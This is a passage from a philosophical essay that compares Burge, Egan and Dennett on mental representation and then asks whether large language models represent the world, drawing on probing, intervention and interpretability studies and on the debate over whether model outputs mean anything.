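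A thermostat has a similar pair of functions. When an engineer connects a temperature sensor to a heater, the sensor acquires the function of indicating the temperature because it now has the function of controlling the heater. It can perform either function without the other. It may register the cold correctly but fail to turn on the heater because the switch is jammed, or it may register the temperature wrongly and still turn on the heater when someone wants it on.

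Vicente accepts that this reply means rejecting the first step of the argument, and with it the usual account of biological functions, because indicating a sudden change isn't an effect of the alarm state. But he thinks Burge has a similar problem. Burge allows that biology can fully explain mere sensing. Yet what a sensory state indicates can also differ from its useful effects, so if the argument worked, it would show that sensing isn't biological either.

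Souza Filho responds to another of Burge's examples, in which false alarms are useful because the running makes the animal stronger and more agile. He thinks the alarm system in this example has two functions, each with its own history of selection, so a false alarm fails at detecting predators but succeeds at exercising the animal. His reply works for that example, but the animal that bolts at every sound gains only by avoiding predators, so we need Vicente's reply for that case.

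Vicente's reply seems right. If the alarm state had occurred at random, running away each time would have wasted energy. So natural selection favoured the state partly because of what it indicates. The reply doesn't specify exactly what the state has the function of indicating, which is what Millikan and Neander disagree about in the case of the frog.

Burge also argues that reductive theories blur the line between sensing and perceiving. If a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, then the magnets in Dretske's bacterium may represent something just as Anna's visual states do. Vicente answers that sensing and perceiving might differ only in degree or complexity. Even if they differ in kind, perception might still be a biological kind, since natural selection could give functions to states that result from formation principles as well as to simpler ones. Souza Filho similarly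 thinks that a teleosemantic theory can include minimum conditions for representation. Constancy could even be one of them.

Vicente finds each of Burge's three arguments weak alone but concedes that they are fairly convincing together. None of them shows that a reduction of representation is impossible, but the replies don't provide one, and psychologists can keep using the notion in the meantime.

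### Shivering, smelling and flying home

Burge's use of constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensory response has also been criticized. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher compare constancy with shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can occur when the temperature hasn't dropped, so even a mere sensory response can go wrong in a way. The remaining difference is that constancy mechanisms respond to things at a distance, and Adams and Maher ask why distance should matter.

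Burge answers that constancy mechanisms separate how things are from how they merely appear. Adams and Maher reply that the pattern of light on Anna's retina is as real as the cup. They also argue that the pattern can't be an appearance, because an appearance presents things as being some way, and Burge himself denies that the pattern represents anything. They doubt, too, that it matters whether the stimulation varies, since seeing a ball, which has the same outline from every side, is no less a perception than seeing a box, which doesn't.

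The ball example isn't decisive, as Adams and Maher admit, because the same mechanisms could deal with both shapes. But their question about distance is a good one. Constancy explains how a state can track the cup rather than the light, which helps with the problem of choosing between them in causal theories. It is less clear why tracking something further away should turn a response into a representation.

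Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, objects that Burge overrules the scientists he claims to follow. Burge concludes that smell and taste mostly don't involve perception because they have few constancies. He also denies that feelings of heat, cold and pain need accuracy conditions. But lukewarm water may feel hot to someone who has been holding ice, and it is natural to say that their sense of temperature has misled them about the water. Burge also thinks that the visual states of a bee flying fast along its route represent nothing. Biologists do ascribe content to those states, and Schwarz thinks Burge dismisses this as a mistake without asking why they do it.

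Schwarz also mentions Bayesian models of perception, which Burge doesn't discuss. In these models, the perceptual system estimates what is in the environment by combining the present stimulus with how likely each possibility was beforehand. According to Schwarz, the models are very successful and use a notion of content that is richer than correlation but isn't tied to constancies.

This is a serious objection, because Burge argues mainly from scientific practice. If biologists have good explanatory reasons for ascribing content to a bee's states, then those states represent something by Burge's own standard. He could give up the claim that constancies are necessary and still hold that representation is basic in psychology.

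### Egan's two kinds of content

Burge draws on the work of the vision scientist David Marr, which Egan interprets very differently. In Marr's 1982 theory, an early stage of vision slightly blurs the image on the retina and then calculates, at each point, how quickly the rate of change in brightness is changing. Mathematicians call this filter the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

To see what the filter does, suppose that after blurring, the brightness along a single row of points is 10, 10, 15, 30, 45, 50, 50. The steps between neighbouring points are 0, 5, 15, 15, 5, 0, and the changes from each step to the next are 5, 10, 0, −10, −5. These changes go from positive to negative in the middle of the row, where the brightness is rising fastest. Marr called such a place a *zero-crossing*, and in ordinary scenes zero-crossings often correspond to the edges of objects.

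Egan distinguishes two kinds of content that people ascribe to the filter. The first is *mathematical content*, the numbers that the filter's inputs and outputs stand for. This content is essential to the theory, because anyone who describes something as computing a function is already interpreting its states as standing for numbers. Mathematical content doesn't depend on the filter's surroundings, since the same circuit would carry out the same calculation if it were part of an ear or if light behaved differently.

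A mathematical description also shows what very different systems have in common. In Shadmehr and Wise's theory of movement, the brain plans how to reach for an object by subtracting the hand's position from the object's position. A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure are relative to his home port can find his course by the same subtraction.

The filter's *cognitive content* concerns things in the world, such as edges. Scientists ascribe it to show how the calculation helps an animal see its surroundings. Egan calls this content an "intentional gloss" and doesn't count it as part of the theory proper. She thinks the choice of gloss depends partly on the task scientists want to explain, how the animal uses the states, and what readers will find easy to follow.

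She illustrates this with an imaginary mechanism called Visua, which calculates depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes. Its states occur when there are edges nearby. A physically identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, goes into the same states when there are shadows, and keeping track of shadows helps the creatures there see where things are. A scientist who wants to sell one textbook on both planets can't write that the mechanism represents edges or that it represents shadows, so she invents the word "edgedows" to cover both. The book sells badly because readers on each planet need an appendix to connect edgedows with what they wanted to know about.

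Egan agrees that the surroundings matter to whether "edge" is the right word on Earth, but thinks they leave too many candidate contents to settle it without the readers. Any state has both nearer and more distant causes, and no natural relation selects one of them. She considers it "something of a fool's errand" to ask which content the frog's detector really has.

Misrepresentation is still possible on this view, but only in relation to a task. If a shadow in poor light puts the filter into the state that edges usually produce, we say that it has mistaken a shadow for an edge. We call this a mistake because the calculation, though correct, didn't help the animal see what was there.

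### Whether the gloss explains anything

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks there is no meaningful question about what the states in a theory like Marr's are about. When scientists write that a state represents an edge, he takes this to be loose talk that helps them sort states by their role in processing. Egan needs to say why her gloss isn't loose talk too. She counts some facts about the environment as part of the theory proper, such as the fact that sharp changes in brightness at several scales usually mark a physical boundary. She thinks these facts and the mathematics are strictly sufficient to explain how the filter helps animals see, but if so, the gloss seems to explain nothing.

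She answers that scientists began by asking how animals see what is around them, not by asking about numbers. Until someone connects the calculation with edges and objects, we can't tell whether the theory has answered that question. Chomsky can't make this connection, because on his view the states aren't about anything external.

This is a good reason to keep the gloss, but it shows only that readers need it to recognise the explanation. Egan seems willing to accept this, since she writes that contents play "mainly an expository role". The question the scientists began with raises a harder problem, because Anna's ability to see the edge of the table is already a fact about representation. If that fact holds independently of our interests, explaining it takes more than a gloss. If it is only a description that suits our interests, Egan is closer to Chomsky than she suggests.

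Egan thinks computational theories can make progress in explaining intentionality, though she doesn't claim they have already explained it. She thinks they would fail if they explained the mind's ability to represent by positing inner states with the same unexplained ability. That is a fair criticism of some theories, but it leaves us without an account of Anna's belief that there is milk in the fridge, which was true or false before any scientist studied her.

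The mathematical content isn't entirely secure either. Kripke's sceptic could point out that a circuit which adds will eventually break or run out of room, so its behaviour fits quaddition as well as addition. Egan accepts that saying a mechanism computes a function with infinitely many possible inputs involves some idealisation. She also says that scientists choose from functions they already understand. So both kinds of content depend partly on what scientists find useful, and their thoughts about what is useful also have content.

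### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett applies a similar idea to everyone's thoughts, including those of scientists. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, or we can use its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also adopt the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly.

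We can learn anything that treating a thermostat as an agent would tell us more easily from its design. But if we know that Anna wants milk and has just seen some in the fridge, we can predict where she will go, while predicting this from physics would be hopelessly complicated. On Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way. This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it.

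Dennett's best-known example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it into Q. We call this a mistake because the people who built and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same stock as American quarters, and a machine like this can't tell the two coins apart. The move changes nothing inside the machine, but it can change what the machine's state means. If the local Pepsi company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the state now means that someone has inserted a quarter-balboa, and American quarters produce mistakes. If the machine arrived by accident, the first coin it accepts produces a state that means nothing,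 though somebody may soon find a use for it.

Most philosophers would accept this about the machine, because its states have only derived intentionality. Dennett claims, controversially, that the same is true of people. He imagines moving a man called Jones to a planet with "schmorses" instead of horses, which only an expert could tell apart. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he believe falsely that it is a horse, or truly that it is a schmorse? Fodor, Dretske, Burge and Kripke would expect a definite answer, even if it is hard to discover. According to Dennett, if two interpretations of a person are equally good, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

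### Robots and genes

Dennett supports this claim with a story about a robot. In the story, you want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so you have your body frozen and build a robot to protect it until 2401. The robot has to find energy, escape from danger, learn from its mistakes and make deals with other robots. Some philosophers would say that its states have only derived intentionality, because you designed it for your own purposes. Dennett argues that if so, our intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed us in much the same way, as what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for our genes.

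The story is effective against the view that nothing designed could have original intentionality. It is less effective against the idea of original intentionality itself because, as Dennett accepts, natural selection has no content of its own for our thoughts to borrow. Someone who thinks, like Oreffo, that derived intentionality is borrowed content could reasonably conclude that the robot's states might also have original intentionality.

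*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims that Dennett seems to want to establish: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. The paper argues that his discussion establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. Some of the claims also conflict, since someone who rejects the distinction can't say that people have only the derived kind. Dennett would do better to rely on his claim that no facts about what people think go deeper than the best interpretation of them.

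### The interpreter's own thoughts

Interpretationism faces an obvious objection. If Anna has beliefs because of how someone could interpret her, the interpreter must be able to think about Anna. Those thoughts must have content, which it seems could come only from another interpreter. Adams and Maher quote a similar argument from the philosopher John Haugeland, who compares derived intentionality with the image in a photocopy. A photocopy may be made from another photocopy, but the series must start with an image that isn't a copy.

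Dennett can reply that Anna doesn't need an actual interpreter, because her behaviour follows a pattern that would make the predictions succeed, whether or not anyone notices the pattern. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes him as holding that intentionality is rooted in a stance we are free to adopt or not, an idea that has drawn a lot of criticism. But although we can choose to treat a rock as a rational agent, our choice doesn't determine whether this will help us predict what the rock does.

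This stops the regress, but the pattern is hard to describe without mentioning minds. Anna's behaviour fits it because she does what a rational agent would do if it *believed* there was milk in the fridge and *wanted* some. Interpretationism therefore doesn't meet Fodor's demand for a reduction. Dennett could accept this, since he isn't looking for a hidden fact that constitutes each belief. But he would then be using the concepts of belief and rationality without reducing them, as a conceptual primitivist does.

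Other critics imagine a robot that behaves exactly as Anna does in every situation but has no thoughts. Dennett denies that this is possible, because he thinks anything that acted like a person in every way would have a mind. He may be right, but his answer doesn't explain why what goes on inside Anna should matter so little. Burge and Egan both classify systems partly by the processes that produce their behaviour, so neither has to treat Anna and the robot alike just because they behave alike.

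### What experiments could settle

Egan describes how the psychologist Randy Gallistel credited the Tunisian desert ant with representing its own position, based on when the ant succeeds and fails at finding its nest. Suppose an ant wanders from its nest and finds food 30 metres north and 40 metres east of it. The nest is 50 metres away in a straight line, roughly to the south-west. An experimenter then moves the ant 20 metres further east. If the ant runs 50 metres in the direction that would have taken it home before the move, and searches for the nest 20 metres east of its actual location, that is good evidence that it has been keeping a running total of its movements.

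All three philosophers could accept this result and agree about where the ant will search, so the experiment can't show which of them is right. Egan would say that the ant's brain adds up distances and directions, and that we call the total the ant's position to explain how ants get home. Dennett would say that we can predict where the ant will search by treating it as wanting to go home and being wrong about where home is. Burge would ask whether the explanation needs accuracy conditions and, if the state is supposed to be a perception, whether it involves any perceptual constancies.

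Evidence about whether content unites different mechanisms would be more useful. People see depth from the differences between the images in their two eyes, but also from shading and movement, and these require different calculations. If psychologists found laws that applied to every perception of depth, however the brain had calculated it, grouping the states by what they represent would reveal something that grouping them by their calculations didn't. This would favour Burge over Egan. Egan could reply that the different calculations feed into a later stage of processing, which has its own mathematical description. Psychologists would then have to find out whether that stage exists and whether its description covers everything the laws do.

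Dennett's claim that there are no deeper facts is harder to test, but evidence could still count for or against it. Many animals have visual cells that respond to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that these cells are useful because, before there were buildings, almost the only things that looked symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer. So the cells might represent symmetry, or a predator, or the fact that something is looking at you. Dennett thinks that nothing beyond what the cells are useful for can settle which it is. He would be supported if several of these interpretations still explained a fish's behaviour equally well after biologists had learned everything about its brain and history. But if further experiments kept eliminating all but one, we would have more reason to think there was a fact to discover.

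No such result would show that representation is metaphysically basic. Even if psychologists never find a way to do without the notion, someone might still explain what representation consists in, just as physicists explained valence while chemists went on using it.

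## What the explanatory theories say about language models

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model learned to predict moves only from sequences such as "F5 D6 C3", without being given the rules or shown a board.

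The model usually gave legal Othello moves a high probability. It can't have done this just by memorising games, because there are far too many possible games. Othello has only four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game with one particular opening move from the training data, the model did equally well on the games they had removed.

To find out how the model did this, the researchers recorded its internal states and trained *probes* on them. A probe is a small, separate network that learns to identify a feature from another network's internal states. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

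*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, and uses this experiment as one of its main examples.

### Reading a state and changing it

The probes' success doesn't show that the model represents the board. If you know the rules of Othello, you can work out the position from a written list of the moves, even though the list doesn't show the board. The model's internal states might preserve only the list of moves. The researchers trained the probes on many labelled positions, so the probes might have learned the rules and computed the position from the list.

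To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal state. Li and colleagues changed it so that a probe would read a square as, say, black instead of white. The model's predictions then changed to fit the altered board, even when no series of legal moves could have produced that board. If the model had used only a list of moves, and the probes had computed the board from that list, changing what the probes read wouldn't have had this systematic effect.

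The same method works for grammar. After "I ate these", a language model gives "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers alter the state that a probe classifies as plural, and "apple" becomes more likely, they have evidence that the model uses that state to track grammatical number.

An intervention shows that the model uses a state, but the way it uses that state may be complicated. Later work on the Othello model suggests that it computes the next move from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. This isn't evidence against the model representing the board, but it does make the model less like a person who understands the game.

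### Evidence from commercial models

The Othello model is tiny and does only one thing. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They traced the chains of internal steps that led from particular questions to particular answers, and Goldstein and Levinstein report three of their findings:

- When the model writes a rhyming poem, features for possible rhyme words become active before it writes the line that ends in one of them.
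- It answers some questions by combining facts that it stores separately, as a person might work out the capital of a state after hearing the name of another city there.
- The same core features become active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate machinery turns the result into the right language.

In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues described *activation oracles*, which are language models that take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The oracles could detect problems that further training had introduced into a model, even though the researchers hadn't trained them on such cases. But an oracle only reads the internal states, so we need to intervene on those states to find out whether the model uses what the oracle describes.

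### Four conditions for representation

Whether any of this amounts to representation depends on what representation requires. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit this information.
- By exploiting it, the system can behave robustly in ways that relate to the feature, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
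- The state plays a part in the mechanisms that produce this behaviour.

One thing carries information about another if learning about the first reduces our uncertainty about the second. The standard measure is I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is our uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose that a certain Othello square is occupied in half of all positions. Our uncertainty about whether it is occupied is then one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If an internal state always matches the square, no uncertainty remains, so the state carries one bit of information about the square. If the state is right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it carries about 0.53 bits.

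Carrying information can't be sufficient for representation, because the state carries exactly as much information about the square as the square does about the state, yet the state doesn't represent the square. Information is also too common. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but nobody uses the map to find out about ink, so on Yetman's account it doesn't represent ink. The map's use must also depend on the information it carries. Someone who can only mop up spilled milk with the map isn't using its information about the streets.

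The Othello model's states seem to meet all four conditions. Yetman argues that some of what large language models do meets them too, because we can't explain it as the work of an enormous table of memorised answers. In a 2023 experiment that supports this, Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add as we do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first, it did perfectly on the sums it had trained on and poorly on new ones, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new sums too. It had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add by moving along it, and the parts that stored memorised answers had gone.

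But on Yetman's account, a state can represent any feature, including a feature of the text. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only the words people use. To answer that question, we need a theory of what gives a state its content.

### Causes at one remove

Text about milk, rather than milk itself, directly causes internal states in a text-only language model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people write such text partly because of milk, so a causal chain still connects milk to the model. Anna's thoughts about Aristotle also depend on a long chain of other people's words. Causal theories have to allow for indirect connections in any case. In Stampe's example, a barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, even though neither causes the other.

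But the connection between words and things is looser than this suggests. Williams (2025) observes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future. The word "milk" in a sentence is therefore a poor guide to whether there is any milk near the writer.

A long causal chain also makes the disjunction problem worse. Landau and Keren point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that the problem applies to neural networks as much as to frogs. For a language model, the chain includes milk, people's beliefs about milk, and the word "milk". The word corresponds to the pattern of light on the frog's retina.

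Dretske answered the problem of nearer causes in 1986 by requiring that an animal be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. The finding about English, French and Chinese suggests that some language models come close to meeting this requirement, since no particular word is needed to activate the feature. The evidence would be stronger if the feature also became active when a user made up a new word for milk and explained it. Even then, the feature might represent *talk* of milk, in any language, rather than milk itself.

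### Functions from training

A language model has no evolutionary history, but training might give its states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection because training preserves weight settings that reduce errors. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces errors, since both processes set a standard of success. That seems right, because teleosemantics already allows functions to come from learning, which isn't random either. As Landau and Keren note, Shea accepts that even Swampman's states could acquire contents once he had begun to learn from his successes and failures.

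It is harder to say *which* functions training confers. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. Asked for the capital of Poland, a language model answers "Warsaw". The answer is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

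Williams identifies a model's task by asking which kind of success shaped its behaviour during training. During *pre-training*, the model learns only to predict the next word. If people often write something false, the model does better by predicting the falsehood. Later, during *fine-tuning*, developers ask people to rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A second network learns to predict these ratings, and its scores guide further changes to the model. A false answer can now receive a low score *because* it is false. So on Williams's view, pre-training alone gives a model the task of predicting words, and fine-tuning can add the task of answering truthfully.

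Human raters don't notice every mistake, though. If they prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, fine-tuning favours convincing answers, whether or not they are true. The argument is strongest where someone can check the answers without relying on raters' opinions. For example, if a program scores code by running it, training favours code that works.

Pre-training accounts for most of what these models can do, so it may also seem odd that fine-tuning should make so much difference. But a model's task doesn't settle what its states represent. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words, since some representation of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. Williams agrees that this is possible. A model might start from a representation of the actual capitals and then adjust its answer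 if the text seems to come from someone who is bad at geography. Or it might just rely on which names tend to occur together. Either method would work for prediction, so we have to look inside a model to find out which it uses.

### Maps made from text

Training on text alone can give a network's internal states a structure like that of things in the world. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that names for similar colours produce similar internal states, although the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark later trained probes on Llama 2 models. The probes' readings for place names looked like a map of the world when plotted, and their readings for events fell roughly into chronological order.

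Such resemblances are easy to find, and some are accidental. In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that as networks improve, the pattern of similarities among one network's internal states more closely matches the pattern in another, even when one learns from pictures and the other from text. They suggested that all the networks are approaching the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that a match between two networks doesn't show what either represents. They also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger networks give more opportunities for chance matches. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the matches disappeared, though some on a smaller scale remained.

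Williams adopts Shea's requirement that the system exploit the correspondence, and divides it into two parts. The system's processing must depend on the internal structure, and the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Some pattern in a frog's brain activity might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain relied on that pattern, the match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

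There is some evidence for the first part. Merullo and colleagues gave language models the example that the capital of France is Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland. At a certain layer, the models added a list of numbers to their internal state, which changed their answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same list while the models were processing other countries. "China" became "Beijing", and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The method had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the difference between the state for a country and the state for its capital affected what the model did next.

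This doesn't show whether the structure that matters links countries with their capitals or links their names in text. The two structures are nearly the same, but Williams suggests testing cases in which they probably differ. People may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit the actual capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the most common pairs of names. If the first adjustment improved the model's performance more, that would be evidence that the model exploits a correspondence with the world. Better performance would mean more accurate predictions of the next word for a model that has only had pre-training, and truer answers for a fine-tuned model.

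In 2023, Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment. They altered two models' internal states so that a city seemed to be further from its real location, and the models' answers about which country it was in became much less accurate. Moving the city closer to its real location made the answers slightly more accurate. Williams argues that because the models had only been pre-trained, the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the answers, not their truth. He also criticises the researchers for not comparing these changes with changes that fitted the statistics of the text.

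### The world or the text

The best-known argument that language models can't represent the world is a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in for a long time, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It may send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller think its signals mean nothing to it.

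Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm intuition about what the octopus can represent. They observe that scientists form hypotheses about particles they can't see, and suggest that a clever enough octopus could do the same about what produces the messages. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on strings of symbols. A hidden process generated the symbols by moving between several states, somewhat as changes in the weather might determine what people say about it. The networks never received the hidden states, but their internal states came to encode the probability of each one, as well as information about what would come after the next symbol.

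This is good evidence that a network can recover the structure behind its input. But it doesn't show whether the network represents the hidden process or only patterns in the symbols, because the researchers defined the process entirely by how it generates symbols. The Othello experiment has the same limitation, because the moves determine the board position. Any state that tracks one also tracks the other, whether or not anyone played the games on a real board. The case of capitals is more useful, because what people write about Poland can be false.

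The question is also less pressing for models that process images. Goldstein and Levinstein mention GPT-4o and Gemini, which handle words and pictures in a single network. If the same internal state responds to the word "milk" and to a photograph of milk, it is hard to maintain that the state represents only facts about text. We could still ask whether it represents milk or patterns in the model's input, but the same question arises about frogs and people.

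There is good evidence that language models have representations of some kind. The evidence that these representations are about the world is suggestive but incomplete, and it is stronger for models that developers have fine-tuned for truth or trained on images than for models trained only to predict text.

### From representations to beliefs

Even if a model represents Warsaw and Poland, it may not believe anything about them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes between the concepts active in a system, the propositions it represents, and its attitudes to those propositions. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents that there is an earthquake, it might believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

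Chalmers defines *propositional interpretability* as using an AI system's behaviour and internal mechanisms to find out which attitudes it has. The main challenge he sets researchers is *thought logging*, or keeping a record of a system's most relevant attitudes as they change. A probe that detects a concept isn't enough for this, because the same concept may be present when a system plans a disaster and when it warns someone about one.

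Chalmers defines attitudes broadly, including ones only loosely similar to beliefs and desires, to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. On this definition, a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Burge would presumably object that we can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning accuracy. The definition is useful for predicting what a system will do, but a system that meets it might still lack anything like Anna's beliefs.

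Chalmers compares his project with the problem David Lewis called radical interpretation. Lewis asked how we could work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's version allows the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Researchers who study a language model are in the position of Lewis's interpreter because they can record every number the model computes, but they still need a theory to work out the model's beliefs from those numbers.

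Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour has the right pattern. Language models can now work as agents that write a program over many steps, test it, and change their plan when something fails. We can naturally say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain line contains an error. Goldstein and Levinstein take this seriously but note that users set the agent's goals, that each session usually starts without any memory of earlier ones, and that a small change in a user's wording can change what the system does. The point about goals seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from instructions. The sensitivity to wording is more serious, because we can't use a system's goals to predict its behaviour if those goals vary with the phrasing of a request. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might involve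 a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, but they regard the question as open.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument is more direct, since it doesn't start from a theory of representation or from a model's internal states. The idea is presumably that someone who answers a question normally believes something about its subject, and someone who makes a suggestion normally wants something.

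A sceptic will object that a cash register also "answers" when someone uses it to add 7 and 5. But Chisholm could translate a claim about what a cash register knows into one about keys and slips. Nobody can do this for a chatbot, which responds sensibly to an endless variety of questions, so Cappelen and Dever's starting point is more reasonable for chatbots than for cash registers. This difference doesn't show that chatbots answer questions in the sense that implies belief, which is what the sceptic doubts.

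### What the replies mean

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot's replies do not even mean what their words mean in English. In their view, words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and language models have none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she has seen the animal, but the thing in the window is plainly a cricket bat. Everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat, yet what she said seems to be false. So her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions are always necessary, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so it has its English meaning only if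 someone is using it as English.

The intentions needn't be conscious or complicated. Sita has an *implicit* intention to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even implicit intentions, for three main reasons. A model breaks text into fragments according to how often they occur, not what they mean. It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word is about animals or cricket. And it is trained only to predict fragments.

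The claim about "bat" is true only of the model's first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each later layer changes the numbers for a word based on the words before it. The internal state for "bat" can therefore be different after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out a weakness in the claim that training only teaches prediction, which is that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text.

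Other philosophers deny that speakers need such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her only belief about Peano is false, but she still refers to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that language models can refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he isn't referring to the emperor.

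Two theories of language suggest ways around this requirement. Gareth Evans distinguished two groups of people who use a name. Some know the thing directly, and their use of the name keeps it attached to that thing. Others only take part in the practice of using the name. Anna has never met Aristotle, so she belongs to the second group, but she still refers to him. A language model might refer to things in that way too, although Evans thought speakers must intend to join the practice. On Millikan's theory, people keep repeating a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a new use of the word has its meaning because it belongs to this history. Unlike an ant that happens to trace the word "bat" in the sand, a language model writes "bat" because of how people have used the word before.

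Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's outputs with the ant's trail. They accept that we can learn from the outputs, but think we do so by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. They call the result *ersatz* meaning. Lederman and Mahowald had suggested that the outputs are more like photocopies, which keep the meaning of the original even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier has to preserve meaning, while a language model is sensitive only to statistics. If people wrote exactly the same texts in a language with the same sentences as English but entirely different meanings, a model trained on those texts would produce the same outputs.

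That is true, but it doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless. Anna's atom-for-atom copy on the distant planet makes the same sounds as Anna but is talking about a different man. If surroundings and history help determine what Anna's words mean, they might do the same for a model's words. Two identical models could then write the same sentence with different meanings.

The dispute over outputs also depends partly on the evidence about internal states. If the state that leads a model to write "bat" represents the animal, then by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account it does much of what an implicit intention does for Sita. If the state represents only how people use the word, the output can have its ordinary meaning only if a speaker can take that meaning from the community without intending to.

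## What follows for AI systems if representation is primitive

None of the three kinds of primitivism settles whether machines can have mental representations. If representation is primitive, it doesn't consist of parts that engineers could assemble. But a machine they build might still have it, just as parents who don't know how to assemble a thought have children who think.

### An undefinable concept

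Conceptual primitivists claim only that nobody can define representation in simpler terms. People who couldn't define water could still ask whether there was any on Mars, and scientists found ice there. The concept of representation might likewise refer to a property that some machines have.

If representation is primitive, the concept has no definition, so nobody can prove by definition that representation requires a living body, or that any state which carries information and guides behaviour represents something. Yetman's four conditions would have to be a hypothesis about what representation is, not a definition of it.

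An undefined concept is hard to apply to unfamiliar cases. On Textor's reading of Brentano, we get the concept of thinking by noticing our own mental acts, and we can't notice a machine's. But we can't notice another person's either, so conceptual primitivists must already let us apply the concept to other people on some other basis, such as their behaviour or their having brains like ours.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes between "deep" everyday psychological concepts, whose application to a system depends on how it works inside, and "shallow" ones, which depend much less on this. Shevlin counts belief and desire as shallow, and suggests that language models may deserve limited attributions of both, as a matter of degree. If representation were shallow too, a chatbot's behaviour might be enough for the concept to apply, but if it were deep, a chatbot could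 behave just like Anna without representing anything. An undefinable concept could be of either kind. Shevlin deliberately leaves open whether AI systems have genuine representational content.

### Whether the best explanation needs accuracy

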